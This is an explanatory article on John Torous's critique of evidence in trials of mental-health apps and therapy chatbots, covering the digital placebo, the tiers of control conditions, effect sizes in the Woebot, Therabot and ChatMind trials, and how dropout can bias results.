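# John Torous on Evidence and Control Groups in Trials of Mental-Health Apps and Chatbots

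## What a control group can show, and the idea of a digital placebo

John Torous is a psychiatrist who directs the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard-affiliated teaching hospital in Boston. He studied electrical engineering and computer science as an undergraduate at Berkeley, went to medical school at UC San Diego, and did his psychiatric residency and a master's in biomedical informatics at Harvard, according to the biographical page *John Torous* from ICHOM, an international consortium for measuring health outcomes. He is editor-in-chief of *JMIR Mental Health*, a journal that publishes trials of the kind he criticises. His team also builds tools, including the mindLAMP app platform and a database of mental-health apps.

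Since 2016 Torous has argued that trials of mental-health apps, and lately of AI chatbots, often cannot show what their authors or sellers claim. Much of his argument depends on what the researchers gave to the people who did not get the app.

### Randomisation, controls and effect sizes

People usually download a depression app during a bad stretch. Better stretches tend to follow bad ones whatever the person does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Some episodes of depression also lift on their own, and people who know that researchers are watching may report the improvement they think the researchers want. Falling symptom scores among an app's users are therefore weak evidence that the app helped.

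A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to the app or a comparison group. With enough people, random assignment spreads severity, age, motivation and anything nobody measured about evenly between the groups, and the same amount of time passes for both. If the difference at the end is too large to be luck, it should come from something only one group received.

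The control condition is what the comparison group receives. People in a waitlist control get nothing during the trial and the treatment afterwards. People in an active control get something to use, such as a workbook, another app or a general chatbot. A sham is a control app or chatbot that resembles the treatment but leaves out its supposed active ingredient. The choice of control matters because the comparison cancels out only the effects of things both groups share. A trial of an app against a waitlist therefore measures the combined effect of the therapy exercises, the daily reminders, the sense of finally doing something, and hope.

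Many depression trials measure symptoms with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which people rate nine symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. Other trials use other scales, so researchers convert results into an effect size, written *d* or *g*. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

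### The 2016 argument

The idea of a digital placebo effect comes from *The digital placebo effect* (Torous and Firth, 2016), a three-page paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. Torous and Firth pointed out that patients could already download more than 165,000 health apps, that mental-health conditions had the most apps, and that few data on clinical efficacy supported them. They wrote that researchers had started to explore how such apps might work but had overlooked the placebo effect. They defined the digital placebo effect loosely as "placebo-like effects seen from mobile health interventions, such as smartphone apps". More exactly, it is improvement that comes from using a device and expecting it to help, whatever its therapeutic content.

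Later reviewers have filled in why this might happen. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based Treatment in Psychiatry*, a review from 2019, likens the expectation that technology will help to the reaction to a placebo pill. Another review, *Smartphone-Based Monitoring of Objective and Subjective Data in Affective Disorders*, adds trust in the phone and the degree to which people make it their own, and suggests that merely interacting with an app and getting feedback may lift well-being. Its example is an early study by Kauer and colleagues, in which people who recorded their symptoms on a phone became less depressed without any direct therapy. (Keeping a mood diary is also a standard exercise in some therapies, so one could as well call that result a treatment effect.)

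A person's attachment to their phone might also affect how well a health app works. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance and Human-Computer Interaction* raises this possibility and describes work on phones as "transitional objects" for adolescents, filling the role that a blanket or soft toy has for a small child.

If expectation accounts for much of an app's effect, an experimenter should be able to increase that effect by raising expectation. Stalujanis, Neufeld and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Induction of Efficacy Expectancies* and knew of no earlier attempt with a purpose-built inert app. They gave the app to 132 healthy students in Basel, most of them women studying psychology, for 20 days. Each day it showed a two-minute video, alternating between a green picture and a "sound" supposedly too soft for the human ear. On five days the students also took selfies before and after the video.

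The researchers randomised the students to four groups. One group read at the start that green light and inaudible tones act on a brain region involved in unpleasant emotion and the release of stress hormones. For another group, the app showed a fake analysis of their selfies that reported better mood and less stress, in amounts the researchers had programmed in advance. A third group got both deceptions, and the fourth got neither.

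Expectations fell in all four groups. The overall median dropped from 16 before the programme to 9 on day 20 on the questionnaire's credibility scale, and from 11 to 7 on its expectancy scale. Expectations fell least among students who got both deceptions and those who got neither, so either deception alone seems to have done worse than none. The team had predicted that the group with no deception would have the lowest expectations. They attributed the general decline partly to the long, monotonous programme, and suspected that their instructions were too weak.

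The paper covers only what students expected of the programme and leaves their mood and stress for a later publication, so it doesn't show whether expecting help from a phone makes anyone feel better. Median credibility had already fallen from 16 to 13 after one day, which is a practical problem for anyone designing a sham app. Even if a dull control app is as credible as a lively treatment app at the start, many users may have stopped believing in it by the third week.

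### Eleven kinds of control

By 2023 researchers had run hundreds of randomised trials of health apps for mental and behavioural problems, but they used "control" for very different conditions. "Treatment as usual", for example, could mean that participants were allowed to look for care elsewhere or that they received medication plus psychotherapy. That year Torous, Goldberg, Sun and Carlbring published a typology of control conditions to address this inconsistency.

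They ask five questions about a control condition. Do the researchers intend it to help? How intensive is it? Does its intensity match that of the app being tested? Do people in both groups expect to benefit equally? Do both groups receive it, as when everyone in a trial takes antidepressants and half also get the app? The answers yield 11 types of control condition, which they rank in five tiers by the strength of the comparison.

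| Tier | Control condition | What a better result in the app group shows |
|---|---|---|
| V (weakest) | No treatment, including a plain waitlist | The app does more than the passage of time |
| IV | A minimal placebo; minimal usual care, such as a referral list | The app does more than a little time and attention, or adds something to very light care |
| III | An active placebo, such as an engaging sham; substantial usual care for both groups; a weaker app | The content does more than use and expectation, if the sham really matches; or the app adds to a real treatment; or it beats a limited rival |
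| II | Help away from the phone that is not a frontline treatment | The app beats that form of help |
| I (strongest) | A frontline evidence-based treatment; a comparable app; the same app with one ingredient removed or added | The app beats an established or comparable treatment; with the altered app, only that the one ingredient matters |

A well-matched sham ranks only in the middle tier, tier III, on the grounds that a control nobody intends as treatment can be only so hard to beat, however well it is disguised. The tiers rank controls by how hard they are to beat. A good sham would do better than tier III suggests if controls were judged by how precisely they isolate a cause.

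The typology describes no-treatment controls, such as waitlists, as potentially very appropriate early in a line of research, because stronger comparisons shrink the expected difference between groups and so require more participants. It calls for tougher controls as the evidence matures. On this reading, Torous mainly objects to people running a tier V comparison and then announcing a conclusion that requires tier III or higher.

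The authors concede that the boundaries between the categories are unclear. If a control group rates its mood on a phone every day, one team might call that a weak app, while another might call it an active placebo, a minimal placebo or no treatment at all. The authors say that whoever ran the trial must justify the label, and that a supposed placebo should be reclassified a tier or two lower if it turns out not to match the treatment for intensity and expectation. Ethical concerns can also determine the choice of control group before scientific ones do, since a no-treatment group may be hard to defend where people have little other care or where a community already distrusts researchers.

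### One chatbot, two effect sizes

An invented example shows how much hangs on the choice. Suppose researchers randomise people with depression to a waitlist, a sham chatbot that makes friendly conversation, or a therapy chatbot. After some weeks PHQ-9 scores have fallen by 2 points on the waitlist, 5 points with the sham and 6 points with the therapy chatbot. The standard deviation is 5 points in every group. Then:

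- therapy chatbot against waitlist: (6 − 2) / 5 = 0.8, a large effect
- therapy chatbot against sham: (6 − 5) / 5 = 0.2, a small effect

Both figures are correct, and they describe the same users of the same product. The 0.8 is the relevant figure if people would otherwise get nothing, because it shows that offering them this chatbot leaves them 4 points better off than making them wait. It doesn't show why. Three of those 4 points also appeared with the sham, and a seller couldn't cite the 0.8 as proof that the chatbot's cognitive behavioural therapy works, because the comparison didn't test that. The trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot (one whose replies a large language model composes), also used a waitlist, with 106 people offered the chatbot and 104 waiting, according to The Mental Elf, a blog that appraises mental-health research.

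The 0.2 measures only what the therapeutic content adds, which is 1 point. The chatbot user's score still fell by 6, so the 0.2 does not mean that the chatbot is nearly useless to that person. The estimate also depends on the quality of the sham. It is too low if the sham accidentally contained some therapy, and too high if the sham's users got bored and stopped believing in it.

The effect size of 0.8 is accurate as a comparison with ordinary life only if the people on the waitlist improved as much as they would have outside a trial. People who know they are waiting for help may put off looking for it elsewhere, or feel worse because they were assigned to wait. If the same people would have improved by 3 points outside a trial, the effect size compared with ordinary life would be 0.6.

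Cost partly explains why researchers still choose waitlists. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.8 at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 26 people in each group. For an effect size of 0.2, it needs nearly 400 in each group.

### When the sham is also a treatment

People who build these products object that the sham in the example hardly exists. A sugar pill works as a control because a chemist can take out the drug and leave the rest of the pill unchanged. In software, the parts left over may be what treats the patient. In *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, Lutz, Offidani and colleagues (2022) blamed part of the trouble on definitions that the field inherited from trials of drugs and medical devices. Jacqueline Lutz worked for the company Click Therapeutics at the time and is now a consultant. In a January 2026 commentary,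 *Placebos and ethics in digital therapeutics*, Lutz and Ayearst draw on close to a dozen sham designs and report that controls tend to fail because they are too helpful or too bare. Both advise companies on these trials, so they have an interest in lighter requirements, but they also have more practical experience of shams than most academics.

Lutz and Ayearst's example of an overly helpful control is a word game used in a trial of a digital treatment for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The designers wanted it to be as engaging as the treatment while exercising different mental skills. The treatment outperformed the word game on the trial's main outcome but not on secondary measures of symptoms. Lutz and Ayearst think that regular, structured, distraction-free play may have helped the control group too. They may be right, but the same result would appear if the treatment improved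 performance on the main outcome and did little for symptoms. A trial with only two groups can't distinguish these explanations. Adding a third group on a waitlist would show whether both games helped symptoms or neither did.

At the other extreme, they describe a schizophrenia trial in which the control app showed little more than a timer. Afterwards, 78% of the treatment group and 38% of the sham group correctly guessed which app they had. If everyone had to guess one or the other, 62% of the sham group believed they had the real app, which is more than one might expect with a timer but still less than the 78% in the treatment group. Feedback from some participants suggested that the timer helped, for instance by drawing their attention away from hallucinations.

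*Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* (Bos, Preller and colleagues, 2023), a review by a team from the drug company Roche and a consultancy, explains how such failures can distort a trial's results. A control that is much less engaging than the treatment can make worthless content look effective, and one that keeps some of the active ingredient can hide a real benefit. The review found 313 comparative studies of digital treatments for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Of these, 68 used a sham, and no one had validated any of those shams beforehand as a placebo comparator. Of the 43 sham studies that gave efficacy results, 11 did not report the sham group's results separately, so readers cannot judge whether the sham was inert or helpful.

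Shams are difficult to design, and the existing ones are not very good. A deeper objection is that it is a mistake to try to make one for a talking treatment. Many psychotherapists hold that therapy works partly through attention and the alliance, meaning the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement about what to work on. Lutz and Ayearst extend this to software, arguing that engagement and a "digital working alliance" are often core mechanisms, and that a designer who subtracts them has dismantled the treatment. On this view, the 3 points that the invented sham shares with the therapy chatbot are part of the treatment's effect.

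That is a fair reply to anyone who reads the 0.2 as the chatbot's total benefit, but it does not support a claim about a specific method. If a company says its product works because it delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, the way to test that claim is to keep engagement in both groups and vary the therapy. If engagement and alliance turn out to produce most of the benefit, a free general chatbot might provide them too, and only a trial with an active control would show this. Lutz and Ayearst are right that patients "do not experience placebo-adjusted effect sizes", but a patient deciding whether to pay for one app over another, or an insurer deciding whether to cover it, needs to know what the more expensive one adds.

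### Controls for generative chatbots

A rule-based chatbot follows prewritten scripts, so a designer can at least swap the therapy script for a neutral one. A generative chatbot writes each reply anew, adapts to the person and can sound caring. In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, a review protocol that Torous co-wrote, Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) argue that these qualities may raise engagement and expectation beyond what rule-based apps produce. A control may therefore need to match the chatbot's look, feel and level of interaction, including its notifications, chat and interface, as well as the time people spend and the attention they get, so that only the hypothesised mechanism differs. Their example of a mismatch is comparing a highly engaging chatbot with minimal educational material.

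Torous made a similar demand in July 2026 in *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, an editorial he co-wrote with Birk, Kochhar and colleagues for the journal he edits. It calls for comparators that control for structure, attention, credibility, expectancy and the sense of receiving a plausible intervention. Kaveladze, Schueller and Mohr (2026), in *Popular Online Content as a Treatment-as-Usual Control*, examined one alternative to a purpose-built sham, the material people already find when they look for help online, such as advice videos on TikTok and self-care infographics. Birk and colleagues report that its credibility, and the expectations it raised, followed almost the same course as those of purpose-built programmes. Because such a control is not presented as inert, it avoids part of the problem with shams.

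Druart and colleagues also separate two terms that are often conflated in trial reports. A placebo response is any change that follows a placebo, while a placebo effect is the part of that change caused by expectation, conditioning and similar mechanisms. In the invented trial, the placebo response is the sham group's full 5-point improvement. The waitlist group also improved by 2 points, so the placebo effect can account for about 3 points at most, and probably fewer if friendly conversation is good for people in its own right. The October 2026 meta-analysis *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* finds small-to-moderate improvement in sham groups. That improvement is a placebo response, and how much of it came from expectation remains an open question.

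The protocol by Druart and colleagues defines the language model as an active ingredient whenever it generates words for the patient as part of the intervention, because the language itself may shape expectation and engagement. By that standard, a general chatbot can't serve as a sham control for a therapy chatbot because it contains the same ingredient, but a control without a language model can't easily hold a comparable conversation. Researchers may have to give up on finding one perfect control and state whether they are testing the therapy method or the conversation.

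The planned review will collect trials of patient-facing chatbots published since January 2023. For each trial, reviewers will record what the control group received and whether the researchers justified it, then judge whether it suited the study's stated aim. They will not score controls on a single scale of quality, because different controls serve different aims. This approach is more flexible than the five tiers of 2023. The team expects to find many poorly described and poorly matched controls, and two of its members, Blease and Druart, wrote a 2026 paper titled *Difficulty is not an ethical exemption*. Both are relevant because the verdict on each trial is partly a matter of judgement. When the protocol came out in March 2026, full screening had not begun, and no results appear to have followed by early December.

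## Randomised trials of apps and chatbots, by comparison group

### Pooled trials of apps

In 2017 Joseph Firth, Torous and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms, pooling 18 randomised trials of 22 apps with 3,414 participants. National Elf Service's *Smartphone apps for depression*, an appraisal of that work, gives an average effect size of 0.38 across all controls, 0.56 against inactive controls (mostly waitlists) and 0.22 against active controls.

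Psychiatric News (2017) took the gap to mean that some of the improvement comes from having a device, "a sort of digital placebo". That is a reasonable guess, but the gap doesn't measure a placebo effect, because the two averages come largely from different trials, with different apps and different people. The active controls also varied: other apps, computer programmes, a pencil-and-paper exercise and, in one trial, a face-to-face behavioural treatment. Narrowly beating face-to-face treatment is a much better result than narrowly beating a sham, yet both lower the 0.22 average in the same way.

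The benefit also appeared only in people with self-reported mild to moderate depression (0.52). The team found no significant effect in trials that recruited people with major depression, bipolar disorder or anxiety disorders, but only six of the 18 trials studied clinical populations.

Seven years later, with far more trials available, Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2024) pooled 176 of them in *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps*. They found smaller effects, 0.28 for depression (from more than 33,000 people) and 0.26 for generalised anxiety. For depression, about 12 people would have to use an app for one more to improve than in the control group. The effects remained when the team removed small trials and those at higher risk of bias.

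The 0.28 combines easy and hard comparisons, with more of the easy ones. According to Simply Psychology's *Efficacy of Mental Health Smartphone Apps for Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, a summary of the meta-analysis, 60% of the trials used an inactive control, 23% a placebo app and 11% usual care. If Torous is right, effects should be larger in the trials with inactive controls. Simply Psychology reports that pattern for anxiety, but only among trials in which anxiety was the primary target. Only eight comparisons tested an app against another active treatment for depression. The apps did very slightly worse (−0.08), a difference well within chance. Five of the eight were against face-to-face treatment, which is very little evidence for a claim that apps are as good as a therapist.

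The October 2026 meta-analysis *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* pools the sham control arms of 30 blinded trials that used the PHQ-9. Depression scores in those arms improved by 0.44 on average between the start and end of treatment. The improvement was 0.69 in trials of people with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder and 0.30 in trials of people who weren't patients.

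The 0.44 is a change over time within one group, whereas the 0.28 for apps is a difference between two groups, so the larger figure does not show that the placebo is stronger than the treatment. The 0.44 includes improvement from every cause, because the analysis had no untreated groups to compare with the shams. Participants who started with worse scores improved more, which regression to the mean would also produce.

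The sham controls also had problems. In nine of the 30 trials, only the investigators or assessors were blinded, so participants may have known that they had the lesser version. Some "placebos" contained another treatment, such as stress-reduction training in place of work on trauma. The 0.44 is safest to use for planning. Researchers running a sham-controlled trial should expect the control group to improve noticeably, and should recruit enough people to detect any additional improvement in the treatment group.

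### Woebot against an ebook

The best-known early chatbot trial had a weak active control. For *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (2017), Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile recruited 70 students aged 18 to 28 who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. They randomly assigned 34 to two weeks with Woebot, a largely rule-based chatbot that taught cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) in short daily conversations. The other 36 got a link to a free government ebook about depression in college students. Alison Darcy founded Woebot Labs, which made the chatbot, and the paper lists the company among the authors' affiliations.

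Average PHQ-9 scores fell from about 14 to 11 in the Woebot group and stayed between 13 and 14 in the ebook group, with an effect size of 0.44. The two groups did not differ on anxiety. Among students who finished the trial, anxiety fell in both groups, which the authors took as a sign that the ebook was a fairly strong control. That may be right, but anxiety might also have fallen over the two weeks without either intervention, and the trial had no untreated group to test this.

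In the Woebot group, by far the largest change in depression scores was on the PHQ-9 question about moving slowly or being restless (2.09). Scores on the question about feeling down hardly changed (0.14). Scores on single questions are noisy in a group of 34, but this is not the pattern one would expect from a treatment aimed at negative thinking.

Woebot and the ebook differed in much more than CBT. Woebot sent a message every day or two, asked about students' mood, gave sympathetic replies and followed up on their goals. Students checked in with it 12 times on average. The researchers couldn't track who opened the ebook, but comments from 13 students suggested that those students had read it at least once. About 31% of the ebook group did not provide data at the end, compared with 9% of the Woebot group.

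Fitzpatrick and her co-authors acknowledge most of this, writing that the ebook contained no specific CBT material and that a proper test would compare Woebot with an interactive CBT self-help programme. Yet they conclude in the abstract that conversational agents "appear to be a feasible, engaging, and effective way to deliver CBT". Their data support "feasible" and "engaging", at least for two weeks. They support "effective" only for depression and only in comparison with a link to an ebook, and the trial can't show whether the CBT contributed to the improvement. Torous objects to this kind of gap between a paper's limitations section and its headline claim.

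The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a later trial in which four weeks of Woebot was "noninferior" to a CBT group led by a clinician, meaning that it did not do worse by more than an acceptable margin. That would be a far more impressive result than beating an ebook, but the review adds that the trial reported no effect size or significance testing, so the claim of noninferiority has little support.

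### Therabot and the dispute over it

Therabot, built at Dartmouth College, was the first generative therapy chatbot to get wide attention for a randomised trial. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues published the trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 American adults with clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They asked the treatment group to use Therabot for four weeks, and measured symptoms at four and eight weeks. The waitlist group got access only after the eight-week measurement.

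Among the participants with depression, scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waitlist after four weeks, and by 7.9 and 4.2 points after eight weeks. For anxiety, scores fell by 2.3 points with Therabot and 0.1 points on the waitlist after four weeks, and by 3.2 and 1.1 points after eight weeks. The paper gives effect sizes of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating-disorder symptoms.

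Most of those effects are large by the usual convention, but their size depends on the method of calculation. The depression changes had a standard deviation of about 6 points in both groups, and dividing the 3.5-point difference by 6 gives an effect size of just under 0.6. The published figures must rest on a smaller denominator or on an adjustment in the statistical model. Either choice can be legitimate, but 0.9 suggests a considerably larger benefit than 0.6. People with depression on the waitlist, who received no chatbot, also improved by more than 4 points in eight weeks.

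Torous and Cipriani object to waitlist controls in *A Paradigm Shift in Progress*, a commentary published in December 2025. They write that almost anything is superior to a waitlist in academic research, and that a study using one "can establish feasibility but not efficacy". In support, they quote the editor of *NEJM AI*, who had told a reporter that the field was perhaps at "more like a GPT 1.0 (circa 2018) moment" than a GPT-4 one.

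The second half of the objection is right if "efficacy" means that the therapy in Therabot works. The trial can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effects of everything else that came with the chatbot. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. The trial also gives no reason to choose Therabot over ChatGPT.

The Dartmouth team showed more than feasibility. Adults offered Therabot reported a good deal less depression a month later than similar adults who had to wait. Feasibility means only that people will accept and use a treatment and that researchers can study it, which a team can show without a control group. Under Torous's own 2023 typology, even a positive result in the weakest tier counts for something. "Efficacy against waiting, and nothing stronger" would therefore be a more accurate verdict than "not efficacy".

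Nicholas Jacobson, the Dartmouth trial's senior author, said in the college's announcement that the improvements were comparable to those reported for traditional outpatient therapy. That comparison is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because the trial did not randomise people between Therabot and a therapist. People in the therapy studies may have been more ill, or may have had less reason to expect something exciting. The two sides are closer on whether chatbots are ready for use than their dispute suggests. Michael Heinz, the first author, said in the same announcement that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

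### "Everything beats a waitlist"

Torous had put the point more strongly in November 2025, in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Statement of John Torous MD MBI*, he described a trial of a chatbot for depression and anxiety whose control group was "nothing, a waitlist", and added, "In clinical research, everything beats a waitlist control." For the trial, he cited a letter about Therabot that Gratch and Essig published in *NEJM AI* that August.

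The claim is false if taken literally, and would be even if every app worked. Suppose an app's true effect size against a waitlist is 0.56, the average from the 2017 meta-analysis. A trial with 35 people per group, about the size of Woebot's, would still fail to reach statistical significance roughly a third of the time.

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, published in April 2026, Kuta, Novak and colleagues enrolled 185 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment, and analysed the 147 who completed the first questionnaires properly. They assigned 44 of these to ChatMind, a generative chatbot that delivers solution-focused therapy, in which the client defines a problem and looks for a small step towards solving it. Another 60 used ordinary ChatGPT. The remaining 43 only filled in questionnaires and got ChatMind after the three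 weeks, so they were effectively a waitlist group, though not labelled as one.

The table gives the effect sizes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A positive number favours the first condition named.

| Outcome | ChatMind v. no treatment | ChatGPT v. no treatment | ChatMind v. ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |
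| Depression severity and impairment | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.66) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.51) |
| Anxiety | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.83) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.70) | 0.11 (−0.32 to 0.54) |
| Well-being | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

On three of the four outcomes, the therapy chatbot did not significantly beat doing nothing. Even the PHQ-9 result is fragile. Kuta and colleagues report a P value of .046 after correcting for the number of hypotheses, just under the usual threshold of .05, using one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The more common two-tailed test, with the same correction, would give about .09.

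All four estimates favour ChatMind and the trial was a small pilot, so the results don't show that it is useless. They do show that a plausible product, tested on willing volunteers, can fail to beat a waitlist convincingly on most outcomes. In one category of the 2024 meta-analysis, panic symptoms, the apps did slightly worse than their controls (−0.12), though that difference was not significant either, and not all of those controls were waitlists.

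Waitlist groups also change by different amounts from trial to trial. In Dartmouth's Therabot trial, the waitlist group's depression scores improved by 2.6 points in four weeks, whereas PHQ-9 scores in the untreated group of the 2026 trial rose by about 0.6 points in three weeks. The Therabot participants had been selected for their symptoms, so their scores had further to fall.

The wording Torous used with Cipriani a month after the hearing, "almost anything", is much easier to defend. In the 2017 meta-analysis, effects were larger in comparisons with inactive controls, mostly waitlists, and beating such a control is weak evidence by itself. But the size of the effect still provides some information, which "everything beats a waitlist" leaves out.

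In the same testimony Torous said that no "well-designed, peer-reviewed, replicated research" showed that any chatbot making mental-health claims meaningfully improved clinical outcomes. This statement is more careful, and it depends heavily on the word "replicated". The Therabot trial was peer-reviewed and reasonably large, but a single trial against a waitlist doesn't meet that standard.

### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

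The last column of the table is more relevant to Torous's argument than the waitlist comparison. Kuta and colleagues believed their trial was the first to compare two generative chatbots with an untreated group. If solution-focused therapy adds something to a conversation with a language model, ChatMind should have outperformed ChatGPT, but the difference between them on the PHQ-9 was 0.03.

However, the confidence interval runs from −0.39 to 0.46, so either chatbot could still have a moderate advantage. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a very large effect, and the groups were too small for the lack of a significant difference to show that the chatbots were equally good.

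The researchers told the control group to talk to ChatGPT as if it were an AI therapy chatbot, about whatever was bothering them, so it wasn't a neutral control. The ChatGPT group was also more likely to complete all nine sessions (62%, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group). Kuta and colleagues suggest that ChatMind's promo code put some people off, and that its structured sessions may have been less engaging than an open conversation. If so, ChatMind's therapy could have been more effective per session and still produced similar results overall.

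More than a third of the 147 participants were also missing by the end, though the paper gives two different counts. According to its text, 92 completed the final questionnaires, while its participant table lists 76 dropouts, which would leave 71.

The benefit was modest for both chatbots. PHQ-9 scores improved by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues put the smallest change that patients would find important at about 3.3 points.

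This result is still awkward for companies that sell therapy chatbots. The trial used the free version of ChatGPT from late 2024 and early 2025, which ran on GPT-4o, a model well behind those available now. A company that claims specialised therapy design makes the difference would need a larger trial of the same kind to show it.

### Pooled trials of chatbots

Trials of generative chatbots are small, and so far there are too few to pool in a meta-analysis with much confidence. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) combined 15 studies, some of them not randomised, in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*. Rule-based chatbots had a small, barely statistically significant effect on depression (0.27). The estimate for chatbots built on language models was higher, 0.41, but its confidence interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, which includes both serious harm and a larger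 benefit than most psychotherapy achieves.

In *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, Zhang (2025) pooled 14 randomised trials of generative chatbots, including some hybrids, and found a barely significant effect of 0.30 on problems such as depression, anxiety and stress. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new and similar setting would probably fall, was −0.85 to 1.67. None of the trials had a low risk of bias; nine, including Therabot's, raised some concerns, and five were at high risk.

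In this meta-analysis, trials with passive controls did not show significantly larger effects than trials with active ones, which seems to count against Torous. But 14 trials give little power to detect such a difference, and the "active" controls included routine care and reading material. Zhang also excluded any trial whose control group used a chatbot, so the analysis does not cover the comparison Torous most wants, between a therapy chatbot and a chatbot that offers conversation without therapy.

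A different split compared chatbots by purpose. Those designed mainly for company or emotional support had an average effect of 0.77, while those designed for a specific task, such as giving information or working through exercises, had an effect of almost exactly zero. The trials differed in too many other ways to show that the conversation matters more than the method. They included chatbots that helped Chinese students to practise spoken English and chatbots that explained anaesthesia to patients before surgery, with anxiety as the outcome. A chatbot's failure to calm patients before an operation is weak evidence about therapy for depression.

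Torous and Cipriani ask the same question directly: are chatbots effective at therapy, or do some people benefit from talking to any chatbot, even one that offers no therapy? Torous's critics could easily use against him the pair's concession that they would call it "very impressive and exciting" even if a therapy chatbot did no better than a digital placebo, such as one that makes small talk about the weather.

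Torous helped to name the digital placebo, so it is a large concession for him to accept that a product can be useful to patients even if its maker is wrong about why it works.

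## Evidence on use, dropout and funding

Even a trial with a good control group can give misleading results if there is attrition, meaning that participants drop out or stop supplying data before the trial ends. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but they may not stay similar if one group loses more people than the other, or different kinds of people. In the Woebot trial, the share of participants who gave no data at the end was more than three times as large in the ebook group as in the chatbot group.

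### How dropout can distort a randomised trial

In an invented example, researchers give 100 people a depression app. Sixty finish the programme and improve by 6 points on the PHQ-9 on average, while the other 40 leave and improve by only 1 point. The average improvement for everyone assigned to the app is (60 × 6 + 40 × 1) / 100 = 4 points, which is 2 points lower than the average for finishers.

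Now suppose that 100 people in a comparison group all stay to the end and improve by 4 points. Offering people the app made no difference on average, but counting only the finishers would make the app appear 2 points better. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that is an effect size of 0.4, larger than the 0.28 for depression in the 2024 meta-analysis of 176 app trials.

The usual safeguard is intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers count every participant in their originally assigned group, including people who never opened the app. A clinic can use the result to estimate the average effect of offering the app to similar patients.

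In the example, this requires knowing that the 40 leavers improved by 1 point, but people who abandon an app often stop answering questionnaires too. The researchers then have to estimate the missing scores. If they assume that leavers did as well as finishers, the average goes back up to 6. If they assume that leavers didn't change, it is 3.6. Better methods use whatever each person reported before leaving, but they usually assume that data are "missing at random", meaning that leavers would have done as well as people with similar records who stayed. Nobody can check this from the trial's data, because the scores needed are the missing ones. Careful researchers repeat the analysis under more pessimistic assumptions to see whether the benefit remains.

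Some people stop using an app because they feel better. If enough of them do, counting only the people who finish the trial makes the app look worse than it is.

### How many people drop out of app trials

Torous and colleagues pooled 18 randomised trials with 3,336 participants in *Dropout rates in clinical trials of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms* (2019; in print 2020). The average dropout rate was 26.2%, or 47.8% after correction for publication bias.

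The 47.8% figure is partly a guess. It comes from a correction called trim-and-fill, which uses lopsidedness in the published results to estimate how many trials are missing, then adds imaginary trials to balance them. The team also found that larger trials had higher dropout rates, and a real difference of that kind could produce the same lopsidedness even if no trials were missing.

Dropout did not differ between depression apps and placebo apps, which is somewhat reassuring about sham-controlled trials. Dropout was lower in trials that offered human feedback or let people monitor their mood in the app, though those trials may also have differed in other ways.

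As The Mental Elf explains, the team counted people as dropouts if they missed the research assessments after treatment, and used this as a proxy for engagement (how often, how long and for how many weeks people use a tool). The proxy can be inaccurate because someone may delete the app in the first week and still fill in the last questionnaire, especially if paid to. According to *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps*, a later meta-analysis, up to 60% of participants in clinical trials fail to complete all the modules.

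In November 2025, Claudia Liu, Torous and colleagues published a larger analysis in *JAMA Psychiatry*, with less alarming results. It pooled 79 trials of apps for depression and anxiety. Attrition averaged 18.6% at the end of treatment and 28.4% at later follow-up, according to AJMC's *Addressing Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Mental Health Apps* (2025). The first figure varied widely between trials, with a prediction interval of 2.4% to 68.3%. These averages are not unusually high compared with the team's figures for other treatments, quoted in HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025), of about 17% in trials of face-to-face psychotherapy and 15% to 30% in drug trials.

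Uneven dropout may be more of a concern. In the same analysis, people given an app were on average 49% more likely to drop out than people on a waitlist, so if 15% of a waitlist group left, about 22% of the app group would. The prediction interval was again wide, and dropout did not differ meaningfully between app groups and active controls. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, published in March 2026, reports a smaller gap across 169 trials with all types of comparison group, with dropout of 28.0% for apps and 23.7% for controls. Waitlists therefore have a second weakness besides the one Torous usually stresses, but uneven dropout would often make an app look better only if researchers ignored the people who left or estimated their outcomes too favorably.

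### Use outside trials

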